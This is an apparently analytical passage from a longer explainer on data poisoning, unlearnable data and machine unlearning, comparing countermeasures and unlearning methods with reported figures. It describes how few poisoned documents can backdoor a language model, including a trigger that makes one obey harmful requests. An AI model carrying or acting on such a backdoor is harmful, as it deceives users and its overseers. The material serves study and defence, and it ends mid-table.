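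Unlearnability, by contrast, is often easy to overcome by restarting training with adversarial training. Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with error-minimising noise and measured 13.20% accuracy on clean images. Adversarial training with a perturbation limit of 4/255 raised accuracy to 88.62%, compared with 89.51% for clean data under the same training. This method requires more computation, and the resulting accuracy is about six points below the 94.66% from ordinary training on clean data.

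Li and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in their survey that adversarial training can weaken unlearnable data, which is hard to reconcile with calling the disruption irrevocable. A trainer may also avoid the noise's effect by accident. *Unlearnable Clusters* found that existing methods stop working when the trainer sorts the images into different classes from the ones used to compute the noise. If the photographer computes her noise by species, a company that sorts birds by habitat might still learn from her pictures.

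Liu and colleagues designed noise to resist adversarial training, and it limited a ResNet-18 to 31.92% accuracy under the conditions that defeated ordinary error-minimising noise. The protection depended on the network, as a DenseNet-121 reached 77.85%, not far below its 83.27% on clean data. In a small face recognition test with ten people, even ordinary error-minimising noise remained largely effective. Accuracy after adversarial training was 19.72%, compared with 50.56% for clean photographs.

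Neither a backdoor nor the damage from unlearnable data is reliably permanent or reliably removable. Li and colleagues are right that a company can keep using a backdoored model on ordinary inputs, whereas a model ruined by unlearnable data is useless until somebody retrains it. But the company can detect the ruined model with an ordinary accuracy test. A backdoored model passes that test, so the company may not know there is a backdoor to remove.

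### The 250-document study

The main experiment by Souly and colleagues is hard to place among the five techniques. The attack reduces availability by making a language model produce gibberish, but it does so only after a trigger, as a backdoor does.

They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model had about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. For each combination of model size and amount of text, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They ran each setup three times, which produced 72 models.

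A poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text. The trigger came next, followed by 400 to 900 tokens chosen at random. To test a model, the researchers gave it 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the *perplexity* of what it wrote:

perplexity = exp((1/n) Σ −ln p_i)

Here p_i is the probability of the i-th of n tokens, so perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy loss. Random-looking text has a high perplexity because each token is hard to predict from the ones before it. The researchers counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

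With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while text without the trigger stayed coherent. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack didn't require more poisoned documents for the largest model, even though it trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

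Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

Clean data counteracts unlearnable data much more than it counteracts a backdoor. When a fifth of CIFAR-10 was left clean, most of the damage from Huang and colleagues' noise disappeared, probably because clean images teach the network to handle the ordinary inputs on which the data's owner wants it to fail. Clean documents don't teach a model what should follow a backdoor's made-up trigger, because they don't contain the trigger.

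Souly and colleagues call their attack a "denial-of-service" backdoor. "Denial-of-service" describes the harm, and "backdoor" describes when it happens. The attack is also a backdoor under the procedure used here, which sorts attacks by the inputs the model gets wrong. It isn't availability poisoning, because the model's overall performance doesn't fall, and it isn't unlearnable data, because the model can still learn from the ordinary text in the same documents.

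The case shows that an attacker's chosen output needn't be a particular label. No single string of gibberish is the correct output, so the researchers had to measure a difference in perplexity instead of the usual attack success rate. Under NIST's taxonomy, the attack's goal would be an availability breakdown, but its method would be a backdoor, which the taxonomy normally lists as an integrity violation.

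Anthropic describes the backdoors in the study as simple and the behaviour they trigger as low-stakes, and more complex harmful behaviour might need more examples. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, so the experiments don't show whether the number of examples needed stays constant in much larger models.

The classification also depends on the trigger being rare. If a share r of ordinary prompts contained the trigger and it worked with probability s, the model would fail on about r × s of all ordinary prompts. For a made-up string, r is practically zero. If the trigger were a phrase found in 30% of prompts and always worked, it would ruin 30% of ordinary answers, and the attack would amount to availability poisoning. But a phrase that common would also appear throughout the clean training text, followed by sensible sentences, so 250 documents would probably no longer be enough to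 make the trigger work.

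## Telling unlearnable data from machine unlearning

Most people who ask a company to remove their data from a model did not alter the data before releasing it. Unlearning therefore usually has to remove the influence of data that the model has already learned well.

### Deletion rights and exact unlearning

The right to erasure, Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, requires organisations to remove a person's information from the data they hold. Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld note in *Hard to Forget* that strict interpretations extend this duty to trained models. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang had already called the technical task "machine unlearning" in a 2015 paper on making systems forget.

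Exact unlearning, or retraining from scratch without the pictures, is the surest way to comply, but it takes a lot of computation. Sharded training reduces the computation if the company plans ahead. The company splits its training set into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers when the app is in use. Each picture influences only the model trained on its part, so deleting a picture means retraining one model on a twentieth of the data.

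How much retraining this avoids depends on how the pictures are divided among the parts. If the photographer's three thousand pictures are scattered at random, each part holds about 150 of them and the company has to retrain all 20 models. If the company kept each contributor's pictures together, it would have to retrain only one. Using more parts reduces the retraining for each deletion, but the company then has to train and store more models, each on less data.

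### Approximate methods

Zhang and colleagues sorted 123 papers on approximate unlearning by method. Of these, 64 use fine-tuning, 17 use gradient ascent and 11 use influence functions. Only 25 of the 123 papers offer a formal guarantee, and none of those 25 uses gradient ascent.

To see how the three methods differ, suppose a model has a single parameter θ and always predicts that number. Its training data are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and its loss is the sum of (θ − x)²/2 over the data, which is lowest at the average, θ = 4. The company now has to forget the 10. Retraining on 1, 2 and 3 would give θ = 2.

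- Fine-tuning continues training on the data that remain. If each step subtracts 0.1 times the average gradient, θ falls from 4 to 2.70 in ten steps and keeps getting closer to 2.
- Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forgotten data. With the same step size, θ moves to 3.40, 2.74 and 2.01, then to 1.22, and the steps keep growing. Nothing in the method makes it stop at 2.
- An influence function estimates in one calculation how far the parameters would have moved without the forgotten data.

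The last calculation relies on the fact that the gradients of all the training data cancel out at the end of training. The gradient of the remaining data is therefore the opposite of the gradient of the forgotten data, and one correction step gives

θ_new ≈ θ + H⁻¹ ∇L(F; θ)

Here F is the forget set and H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the loss on the remaining data curves. In the example, the gradient for the 10 is 4 − 10 = −6 and H is 3, so θ_new = 4 − 2 = 2. (Zhang and colleagues print the formula with a minus sign, which would give 6.)

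The answer is exact here because the curvature is the same everywhere. In a neural network the curvature varies, and H has a row and a column for each of millions of parameters, so researchers have to approximate it. A network also has no single correct set of parameters to aim for, since two training runs on the same data end with different ones.

### A definition of successful unlearning

Formal definitions deal with this randomness by comparing probabilities. Let S be any set of possible parameter settings, such as all those with which the app labels a certain hawk "sparrow". A procedure achieves *(ε, ζ)-unlearning* if both of these hold for every S:

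P(unlearning ends in S) ≤ e^ε · P(retraining ends in S) + ζ

P(retraining ends in S) ≤ e^ε · P(unlearning ends in S) + ζ

Both numbers should be small, and if both are zero the unlearning is exact. Suppose ε is 0.1 and ζ is 0.01. If 2% of retraining runs produce a model that mislabels the hawk, then at most 0.02 × 1.105 + 0.01, or about 3.2%, of unlearning runs may do so.

The second line rules out forgetting too much. If 95% of models retrained without a picture of a particular sparrow can recognise that sparrow, at least 85% of unlearned models must recognise it too.

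Inspecting one finished model can't confirm this, so the guarantee has to come from a proof about the procedure. Researchers call unlearning with such a proof *certified*. One certified method scales down the parameters to a fixed size and then fine-tunes on the remaining data, limiting the size of each gradient and adding random noise at every step. According to the formula Zhang and colleagues quote for this method, halving ε requires four times as much noise variance if nothing else changes.

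### One reference model, two standards

If someone has altered only part of a dataset and that part is also the forget set, tests of protection and unlearning can use the same reference model, one retrained without the altered part. This model is the clean-subset baseline. The data owner hopes that a model trained on the whole dataset will do no better than the reference on clean test images. A trainer who unlearns the altered part hopes the resulting model will match the reference in every respect, including its mistakes.

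If the whole dataset is altered, the reference is an untrained network that guesses, and low clean accuracy is exactly what the owner wanted.

Low accuracy is much harder to interpret after unlearning. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) give three cases. A model retrained without an entire class should fail on that class. One retrained without a random selection of clean images should still label most of them correctly. If the original model mislabelled the forgotten images, the retrained model's labels for them are unpredictable.

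The photographer's request is like the second case. If the app recognised only 2% of her sparrows after unlearning, something would have gone wrong, probably because the company had pushed the model past the point that retraining would reach, as gradient ascent did in the four-number example. An outsider might use such odd failures to work out whose pictures the company had deleted.

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images in which 90% of each target class carried sample-wise error-minimising noise and 10% was clean. They then retrained it without one part of a class at a time. The results for class 0, the airplanes, show how far the correct score can vary:

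| Network | Altered airplanes | Clean originals of those airplanes | Clean training airplanes | All test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on everything | 100% | 76.99% | 100% | 74.59% |
| Retrained without the altered airplanes | 8.79% | 72.70% | 100% | 74.59% |
| Retrained without the clean airplanes | 100% | 5.36% | 7.11% | 67.12% |

After a method unlearns the altered airplanes, the network should score about 9% on the altered pictures and about 73% on their clean originals. A method that drives both scores to zero is faulty. If a method unlearns the clean airplanes instead, the network should score near 7% on them, because the only airplanes left are covered in noise and the network learns almost nothing about real airplanes from them.

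Retraining also provides a measure of how well the alterations protected the data. Across eight classes, retraining without the altered part of a class lowered overall test accuracy by 0 to 2.3 points. In most classes, then, the altered images had still helped slightly, as they did in the mixtures that Huang and colleagues tested.

### Unlearning a class of unlearnable data

In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced all the airplanes in CIFAR-10's training set with altered versions, trained a network, and then used four methods to remove the class from the network. Their fuller results come from a network with four altered classes and six clean ones. They ran each approximate method at a weaker and a stronger setting. The table shows results for the stronger setting, including accuracy on ships and trucks to check for damage to other classes.

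| Method | Altered airplanes | Clean test airplanes | Ships and trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 100% | 9.90% | 97.55% |
| Retraining | 0% | 0% | 97.35% |
| Fine-tuning | 0% | 0% | 92.55% |
| Gradient ascent | 1.24% | 0% | 83.20% |
| Influence functions | 0% | 0% | 79.60% |

The correct score on airplanes here is zero. All three approximate methods come close, but two of them badly damage performance on the other classes.

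#### Recovery by small parameter changes

Zhang and colleagues checked whether the networks had really lost the class. In a *recovery attack*, they briefly retrained each network on 10% of the clean airplane pictures (about 500), while keeping its parameters within a set distance of their starting values. They tried limits of 0.4 and 0.8, measuring distance as the square root of the sum of the squared parameter changes.

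Any network can learn something about airplanes from 500 pictures, so the useful comparison is with the retrained network after the same attack. Whatever that network gains can't come from retained knowledge of the class.

Networks treated with gradient ascent or influence functions recovered far more than the retrained one, returning close to their state before unlearning and to the level of a network trained on clean airplanes. Zhang and colleagues call this *shallow* forgetting. Fine-tuned networks stayed near the retrained network at a distance of 0.4 and fell below it at 0.8. The methods probably differ because fine-tuning takes many steps on the remaining data, whereas the other two mostly push the network away from the forgotten data, which a little training in the opposite direction undoes.

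The protection was also shallow. Zhang and colleagues trained networks entirely on data made unlearnable with one of six kinds of noise, then ran the attack using a tenth of the clean training set. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, accuracy rose substantially. On 100 classes from ImageNet, two kinds of noise seemed to resist the attack better, but they had offered little protection before it. Networks trained on those images had scored about 56% or 57%, compared with 63.42% for networks trained on clean data.

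#### How protection and unlearning affect each other

Noise makes a class harder to remove. At its weaker setting, the influence-function method reduced accuracy to zero on the training images of all four clean classes tested. For the four altered classes, it left accuracy on the altered training images between 5.29% and 98.33%. Once removed, however, an altered class was generally harder to recover than a clean one. Altering pictures and later getting them deleted may therefore protect their owner better than either step alone, at least if the pictures make up a whole class.

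Unlearning is harder in classes that mix altered and clean images. Retraining cut accuracy on the altered airplanes from 100% to 8.79%, while gradient ascent at its stronger setting left it at 99.93%. No approximate method reduced accuracy on altered images as much as retraining did without harming the rest of the network. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the noise overlaps with the features that identify the class. The one-pixel shortcut seems to overlap less, since accuracy on the altered images stayed high when they used influence functions to forget a class's clean images.

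When the aim was to forget the altered automobiles, the stronger fine-tuning setting instead raised accuracy on their clean originals from 85.93% to 89.16%, compared with 83.88% after retraining. The clean automobiles were still in the fine-tuning data, which may explain the rise.

Something similar happened with text. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open language model, on classification tasks altered with a method called RegText, then tried to make it unlearn three of them. On one of those tasks, the model's accuracy was 76.08% before unlearning, while a model retrained without the task scored 66.07%. Each of three unlearning methods raised the original model's accuracy on the task to between 79% and 81%.

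Some of the reported successes depend on a lenient standard. Zhang and colleagues require accuracy on the forgotten data to be no higher than the retrained network's, but set no lower limit. With one kind of class-wise noise, they highlight a gradient-ascent result as a match for retraining. That network recognised 66.62% of the clean originals of the forgotten automobile images, while the retrained network recognised 88.47%. Under the two-sided definition, this gap of about 22 points counts as a failure.

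Measuring accuracy also doesn't reveal leaks of private information. A *membership inference attack* guesses whether a picture was in the training set, usually by checking whether the model's loss on it is unusually low. Fine-tuning to remove the automobile class raised the attack's success rate on the clean originals of the altered automobiles from 82.22% to 95.88%. The rate was 86.64% even for the retrained network, whose training data contained no automobiles, so a high rate alone is little evidence that a network retains information about the pictures. The increase beyond the retrained network's rate is worrying, and Zhang and colleagues found that none of the three methods reliably avoided it.

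#### A guarantee against recovery, and its conditions

Zhang and colleagues also give a formal limit on how much an attacker can recover. Suppose the attacker shifts the unlearned parameters by any distance up to η, and every parameter then receives random noise with standard deviation σ. With probability at least q, accuracy on the forgotten data will stay below a bound that a tester can estimate without carrying out an attack. The tester makes many noisy copies of the unlearned model, measures each one's accuracy, and finds the value that a share q′ of the copies don't exceed:

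q′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + η/σ)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For q = 0.9 and η = σ, q′ is about 0.989. If 98.9% of the noisy copies score 12% or less on the forgotten class, an attacked model will score 12% or less at least 90% of the time.

The guarantee depends on the noise, so it doesn't cover an attacker who sets the parameters to exact values. It also covers only shifts that are small relative to the noise. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so adding noise of size σ to each one moves the whole set by roughly 3,300σ, far more than a shift of σ. Larger shifts quickly become impractical to certify. At η = 4σ, q′ is so close to 1 that the tester would need more than ten million noisy copies.

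Certified unlearning produces a different model on each run, and testing every one would take a lot of computation. If the unlearning satisfies the (ε, ζ) definition, a second theorem extends the bound from one tested model to another with probability at least e^(−ε) · (p − ζ), where p is the chance that retraining ends within distance η of the tested model. With ε = 0.5, ζ = 0.01 and p = 0.8, that is about 48%. If separate training runs usually end farther apart than η, which is likely in a large network, p is close to zero and the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

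The proof also has a gap. It covers noise around the second model, but the theorem allows an attacker to shift that model by up to η. This shift plus the distance between the two models could reach 2η, and the tester would have to calculate the bound for that larger distance.

### Unlearning as a remedy for poison

The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) covers the risk that people can abuse deletion requests to activate dormant backdoors or other hidden poisoning. More often, researchers have hoped that unlearning would remove poison. A company that finds poisoned examples in its training data could name them as the forget set and avoid retraining the model from scratch.

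#### When the company knows all the poison

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested eight approximate unlearning methods on poisoned models under favourable conditions, giving the methods every poisoned example and up to a tenth of the computing used for the original training. No method matched retraining against every attack.

The results depended heavily on the kind of poison. In one experiment, 1,250 images made with Gradient Canceling, the availability attack described earlier, lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 69.62%. Training all its layers on the clean images for ten more passes raised that to 86.69%, close to the retrained reference's 89.24%. Further training of only the last layers lowered accuracy to 63.80%, and gradient ascent reduced it to chance level. The method that worked best here typically failed against targeted poisoning, even though the network remained accurate on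 ordinary images.

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they tested on simpler linear models. Poison moves the parameters farther than the same number of clean examples would, so a small amount of computation may not move them back. Poison also moves them in directions that clean examples hardly affect, so further training on clean data won't reverse the change, however long it runs.

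They also designed a harmless kind of poison as a test of unlearning. It adds independent random noise to some training images, which barely affects accuracy, and the tester keeps a record of the noise. After unlearning, the tester calculates

I = ⟨g, ξ⟩ / (s‖g‖)

for each image, where ξ is the recorded noise, s is its standard deviation and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the clean image. The angle brackets multiply the two pixel by pixel and add up the results. If the model retains no trace of the noise, I averages zero. A positive average shows that some influence remains.

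Most of the eight methods appeared to have worked under a standard membership inference attack, but the noise test found traces of the forgotten images after all eight. The noise test needs only one training run, while the stronger membership attacks need hundreds of extra models for comparison. But the tester needs access to the model's gradients, which a company is unlikely to give the photographer.

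#### When the company knows only part of it

A company that discovers a poisoning attack will rarely find every poisoned file. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues argue in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) that removing the effects of poison is therefore a different problem from deleting data for privacy. A deletion request lists exactly what to forget, so retraining without those files is correct by definition. After an attack, the company wants the model to behave correctly again, and retraining may reproduce the fault if the remaining data still include poisoned files.

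They tested this by pasting a small white patch onto 1% of the training images, which is 500 images in CIFAR-10, and relabelling them all as class 0. Retraining without the poisoned images that the company had found gave no improvement until it had found at least 80% of them, when 100 were still in the training set. Souly and colleagues found that a few hundred documents were enough to backdoor a language model, which suggests why so few remaining images matter.

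One method, selective synaptic dampening, worked when the company knew only 10% of the poison. It estimates how important each parameter is for the known poison and for the training data as a whole, then shrinks those that matter disproportionately for the poison. It does this without further training, which could bring the backdoor back. But it lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images by 8.94 points, and it did nothing against a second manipulation, in which Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of half the cats and dogs. They found that the backdoor depended on a few exceptionally important parameters, while the confusion between cats and dogs was spread across many.

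In *Potion*, Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) refined this method by making the importance estimate less sensitive to extreme values and automating the choice of how much to shrink. Their procedure increases the shrinkage until the model gives the attacker's label to the known poison only a fifth as often as before. They measured how many triggered test images regained their correct label, as a percentage of what retraining without any poison would achieve.

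| Method | Triggered images corrected | Change in ordinary accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 18.24% | 0 |
| Retraining without the known poison | 40.68% | +0.04 |
| Selective synaptic dampening | 83.41% | −5.68 |
| Potion | 93.72% | −1.41 |

These are averages over two datasets, three amounts of poison, and cases where the company knew of anywhere from 10% to 100% of the poison. The figure for retraining combines cases where it did almost nothing with cases where the company knew of all the poison and retraining worked by definition. When the company knew of only one poisoned image, retraining corrected 19.49% and Potion 68.01%. On CIFAR-10, Potion took about 11 seconds, compared with 141 for retraining.

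Retraining can still work with partial knowledge if the company finds the right examples. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from one input that the model gets wrong because of the poison. The method estimates each training image's influence on that mistake, then changes the input's label and blurs, rotates or recolours it. Poisoned images consistently lose influence after these changes, unlike most clean ones, so the method flags images that lose influence under nearly every change. Retraining without the flagged images brought the attack's success rate below 5% in all six combinations of three attacks and two CIFAR datasets.

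The method found only 19.4% of the 500 images poisoned by Geiping and colleagues' gradient-matching attack on CIFAR-10, but retraining without the images it flagged reduced the attack's success rate to zero. Removing the other 80.6% of the poisoned images instead left the success rate at 100%. Only 3.3% of the flagged images were poisoned, so the company would have discarded about 2,800 clean images to remove 97 poisoned ones. Accuracy on ordinary images was still 91.0%.

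A trainer with partly unlearnable data has much less need to find every altered image. With Huang and colleagues' noise, for example, leaving some altered images in the training set did no harm compared with training on the clean images alone. If nearly all the data is altered, though, finding the altered images would mainly show the trainer how little usable data there is.

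## Testing a claim that data is unlearnable

Papers that introduce a new kind of unlearnable data usually report the clean test accuracy of a network trained on it in the ordinary way. If that accuracy is low, a company that suspects nothing will end up with a poor model. But a company that notices the poor result can try another way of training, so the photographer needs to know more than this accuracy.

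### Giving the trainer the last move

The owner of unlearnable data commits first and can't revise the files when new methods appear. In an attack on a finished model, by contrast, the attacker adapts to the model, and the model's owner can respond by retraining it.

Evidence that data is unlearnable can quickly become outdated, as happened with the one-pixel shortcut. A ResNet-18 trained on images altered this way reached only 11.77% accuracy with adversarial training, the standard countermeasure. In 2023, the same year the shortcut appeared at a conference, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues reached 87.94% by fitting a linear classifier to the altered images, removing the features it had learned from those images, and then training as usual.

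A tester can't run methods that don't exist yet. The nearest substitute is *adaptive evaluation*, in which the tester assumes the trainer knows how the owner made the noise. The tester then designs a countermeasure for that noise. Running older countermeasures is useful but is a weaker test, since the owner may have designed the noise to resist them.

The tester should start with the *threat model*, a statement of what each side has and knows. *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical one. The owner has a surrogate model but knows nothing about the trainer's network or procedure, and the trainer has the altered images and their labels but not the noise. A complete threat model would also state how much of the training set is altered, how many clean labelled images the trainer has, and whether the trainer can start from a pretrained network. The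 number of clean images matters most, because several of the methods below depend on them.

### Several architectures, and the best epoch as well as the last

Protection can depend heavily on the trainer's network, which the data's owner can't choose. *When Priors Backfire* reports fine-tuning pretrained networks on CIFAR-10 images altered with game unlearnable examples. A ResNet-18 scored only 23.17% on clean images, but a ResNet-50 scored 71.42% and a DenseNet-121 72.31%. Networks that started from random parameters also varied in how well they learned. Error-minimising noise designed to withstand adversarial training held a ResNet-18 to 15.18%, but a VGG-11 reached 47.68%.

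The trainer can also keep the network from any point in training. Stopping early gets around class-wise random noise, as described earlier, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues saw clean accuracy peak early with autoregressive noise too. Final accuracy doesn't show such peaks, so a tester should also report the highest accuracy in any epoch (one pass through the training data). Zhu, Miao and colleagues plot training and test accuracy for every epoch, under ordinary training and adversarial training with four limits.

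The trainer needs only a small set of clean labelled images to pick the best epoch. If a network's true accuracy is 60%, a check on 100 images has a standard error of about five percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish it easily from a network at 10%. One employee could label a hundred bird photographs in an afternoon.

### Ways of learning from protected data

#### Augmentation

People who train image models routinely crop, flip or blend the images, which is called *augmentation*. Huang and colleagues tried several kinds against error-minimising noise, and the highest test accuracy they reached was 58.51%.

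Later methods look for transformations that break the shortcut. UEraser, which Tianrui Qin and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes several randomly transformed copies of each image and trains on the copy with the highest loss. A network that relies on the shortcut has a low loss while the shortcut is intact, so a high loss suggests that the transformation has damaged it.

In October 2026, Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, replaced the random search with a learned one:

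1. Train a surrogate on the protected images until it relies on the shortcut, then hold it fixed.
2. Take up to 18 operations, such as shearing, blurring and conversion to greyscale, and adjust how they combine into a transformation T so as to maximise L(f(T(x)), y) − 0.1·R₁ − 0.1·R₂. Here f is the surrogate, and R₁ and R₂ measure how far T moves the image in another network's features and in its pixels.
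3. Train a new network on transformed images. For the first 50 epochs, use whichever of several versions of each image has the highest loss, and for the other 150 epochs use one version.

The transformations were tuned on error-minimising noise and applied to six protected versions of CIFAR-10. The control used transformations chosen at random from the same operations. The table gives a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images.

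| Protection | Learned transformations | Random choice | UEraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | 80.0% | 77.29% | 83.88% |
| Adversarial examples (Fowl and colleagues) | 80.0% | 77.29% | 88.39% |
| Self-ensemble protection | 78.06% | 70.76% | 89.74% |
| Deep-Confuse | 70.34% | 90.44% | 89.66% |
| NTGA | 54.95% | 80.28% | 90.21% |
| Autoregressive noise | 22.10% | 48.01% | 89.36% |

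The learned transformations beat the random choice on the noise they were tuned for, but UEraser, which is three years older, did better on all six protections. Tuning on NTGA raised the framework's accuracy on NTGA from 54.95% to 85.88%, still below UEraser. The first two rows are identical for both new methods, so one of them may be a copying error. A tester who used only the newest method would have concluded that autoregressive noise protects data well, even though an older method raises accuracy to 89.36%.

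#### Adversarial training

In 2021, Tao and colleagues developed a more principled justification for adversarial training. The trainer teaches the network to correctly label every image within a set distance of each training image. If that distance is at least as large as the owner's limit on changes to an image, the clean original is one of those images, so a network that learns to label them all correctly also labels the original correctly. In the two 2021 studies by Huang and colleagues and by Fowl and colleagues, adversarial training brought accuracy back to about 79% and 83%.

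The trainer's limit has to be large enough. Zhu, Yu and Gao varied it against error-minimising noise with a limit of 8/255, without augmentation. Accuracy was only 10.13% at a trainer's limit of 2/255, so a test at that limit alone would have made the noise look robust. Accuracy rose to 18.64% at 3/255 and 69.92% at 4/255. It peaked at 76.53% at 6/255, then declined to 61.70% at 16/255, because large perturbations also make the real content harder to learn.

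Zhu, Yu and Gao explain the failure at small limits with a theorem. If the owner's limit is four times the trainer's limit ε, some class-wise noise exists that a linear classifier can still separate after any change the trainer makes. The proof assumes that

e^(−dε²/8) + e^(−d/50) ≤ 1/(2NC)

where d is the number of pixel values, N the number of images and C the number of classes. CIFAR-10 has d = 3,072, N = 50,000 and C = 10, so the condition holds only if ε is at least about 48/255. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the experiment that the paper offers as confirmation, although the result points the same way.

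#### Orthogonal projection

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues designed a cheaper method for noise that a linear classifier can find:

1. Fit a linear classifier to the altered images for 20 epochs. Its weights form a matrix W with one column per class.
2. Compute a matrix Q whose columns are perpendicular, have length 1 and span the same directions as the columns of W.
3. Remove those directions from the images X by computing X_r = (I − QQᵀ)X, where I is the identity matrix.
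4. Train the final network on X_r.

In the earlier two-feature example, the linear classifier trained on altered data had a weight of 1 on s and 500 on t. Removing the direction of these weights leaves a single feature, roughly s − t/500. A classifier that uses this feature is right on 97.7% of clean inputs, the same as if the data had not been altered.

The method removes ten of the 3,072 dimensions of each CIFAR-10 image. The table shows a ResNet-18's clean test accuracy in their experiments, with adversarial training at a perturbation limit of 8/255.

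| Training images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Orthogonal projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.37% | 87.16% | 90.16% |
| Class-wise error-minimising noise | 14.49% | 85.56% | 89.98% |
| Sample-wise error-minimising noise | 24.56% | 85.64% | 65.17% |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 26.86% | 87.07% | 25.83% |
| Adversarial examples | 7.96% | 85.32% | 14.74% |
| Autoregressive noise | 13.77% | 84.09% | 13.03% |
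| One-pixel shortcut | 15.35% | 11.77% | 87.94% |
| One-pixel shortcut with error-minimising noise | 20.11% | 12.22% | 39.43% |

Each figure is best compared with the one for clean data under the same method. Researchers designed the robust noise to withstand adversarial training, yet it lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by only 0.09 points compared with clean data. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues attribute this to training settings that differed from the original paper's, which is a good reason to vary the settings in any test.

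Projection works best on class-wise noise because every image in a class carries the same pattern, visible even in their average. Adversarial training fails on the one-pixel shortcut because the pixel's value can change by much more than the limit used in training. Of the datasets compared here, only the one combining the shortcut with error-minimising noise resisted both methods.

#### Purification

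A trainer can also try to clean the images before training. The simplest way is to convert them to greyscale or compress them as JPEG files, which discards fine detail. In tests by Zhu, Yu and Gao on eight kinds of protected data, models trained on images cleaned this way reached between 67.11% and 85.64% accuracy. A more elaborate method, DiffPure, adds random noise to mask the owner's perturbation, then uses a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to reconstruct a clean picture.

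Reconstruction also loses real detail. Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearnable Examples Detection via Iterative Filtering*, altered 80% of CIFAR-10 with each of five methods. Average accuracy was 87.47% without purification, 85.91% when they used DiffPure on every image, and 90.61% when they purified only the images a detector had flagged. With 60% altered, purifying every image lowered accuracy by about six points, while purifying only the flagged images raised it by 0.39 points. A test that purifies everything can therefore underestimate the accuracy a more selective trainer would achieve.

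#### Pretrained models

The methods so far require the trainer to do something unusual, but companies often start from a pretrained network simply to save time and data. In *When Priors Backfire*, error-minimising noise held a ResNet-18 to 16.42% accuracy when it started from random parameters, but to only 61.82% when it was pretrained on ImageNet. With transferable unlearnable examples, the pretrained network reached 82.72%, close to the 84.10% it reached when fine-tuned on clean images, so almost no protection remained. Replacing the pretrained layers with random ones, a few at a time, steadily restored the protection.

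Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, found that the early layers matter most. They froze parts of a pretrained ResNet-18 so that training couldn't change them. With autoregressive noise, accuracy was 79.27% when the first two of the network's four blocks were frozen and 12.41% when the last two were. With the early layers frozen, clean and altered images had nearly identical features in those layers (cosine similarity above 0.98).

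Their explanation is that pretrained early layers respond mainly to the coarse structure of natural images, while the noise is mostly in finer detail. Little of the noise reaches the later layers, so they have to learn from the birds in the images.

An owner can compute noise on a pretrained surrogate, but the noise protects the data much less if the trainer starts from different weights. Wang, Ni and colleagues held accuracy to 28% when the weights matched, but it rose to 45% or more when the weights differed. A tester should therefore include pretrained networks that the owner didn't use.

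### Where the newer protections stand

Both 2026 papers propose noise for pretrained networks. *When Priors Backfire*, described earlier, proposes BAIT. Wang, Ni and colleagues propose shallow semantic camouflage (SSC), which keeps the correlations among early-layer features close to those of the clean image so that the noise passes through to the later layers.

| Protection on CIFAR-10 | Trained from scratch | Starting from ImageNet weights | Highest accuracy under a harder test |
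|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | 10.18% | 14.40% | 68.08%, with heavy JPEG compression |
| SSC | 12.34% | 32.96% | 55.29%, with pretraining that strengthens the early layers |

These are large improvements on older noise, but neither protection has been tested against a full set of countermeasures. *When Priors Backfire* plays down the JPEG result because compression at that level leaves visible artefacts, but a company training a classifier has little reason to care how its training images look. Clean images compressed as heavily gave only 73.95% accuracy. BAIT's noise is also class-wise, the kind orthogonal projection works best against, but the paper's main tests cover only three augmentations and JPEG compression. The tests of SSC vary the pretraining and the architecture but include neither adversarial training nor purification.

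BAIT's low score may also be partly due to the training procedure. Fine-tuning on clean data reached only 84.10% in that paper, whereas Wang, Ni and colleagues got above 95% with some layers frozen. A better procedure might also reach higher accuracy with BAIT's images.

Work on other kinds of model is at an earlier stage. *The Pen is Mightier than the Pixel* (2026) suggests that large vision-language models may resist existing noise better because of their size and extensive training. *TextCloak* (2026) extends unlearnable data to text used to fine-tune language models to follow instructions and reason. Clean test accuracy is a suitable test of protection for classifiers but not for image generators. The survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026) lists poor image quality, failed personalisation and misdirected fine-tuning as signs of protection in image generators.

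### What a new final layer recovers

A network with low accuracy may still have learned something about the pictures. The final-layer test by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, mentioned earlier, checks for this. They ran it on a ResNet-18 after each of 60 epochs, using 5,000 clean training images each time, and kept the highest accuracy. The table compares their results for all eleven datasets with the 35.97% from an untrained network.

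| Training images | Highest accuracy with a new final layer | Difference from untrained network, in points |
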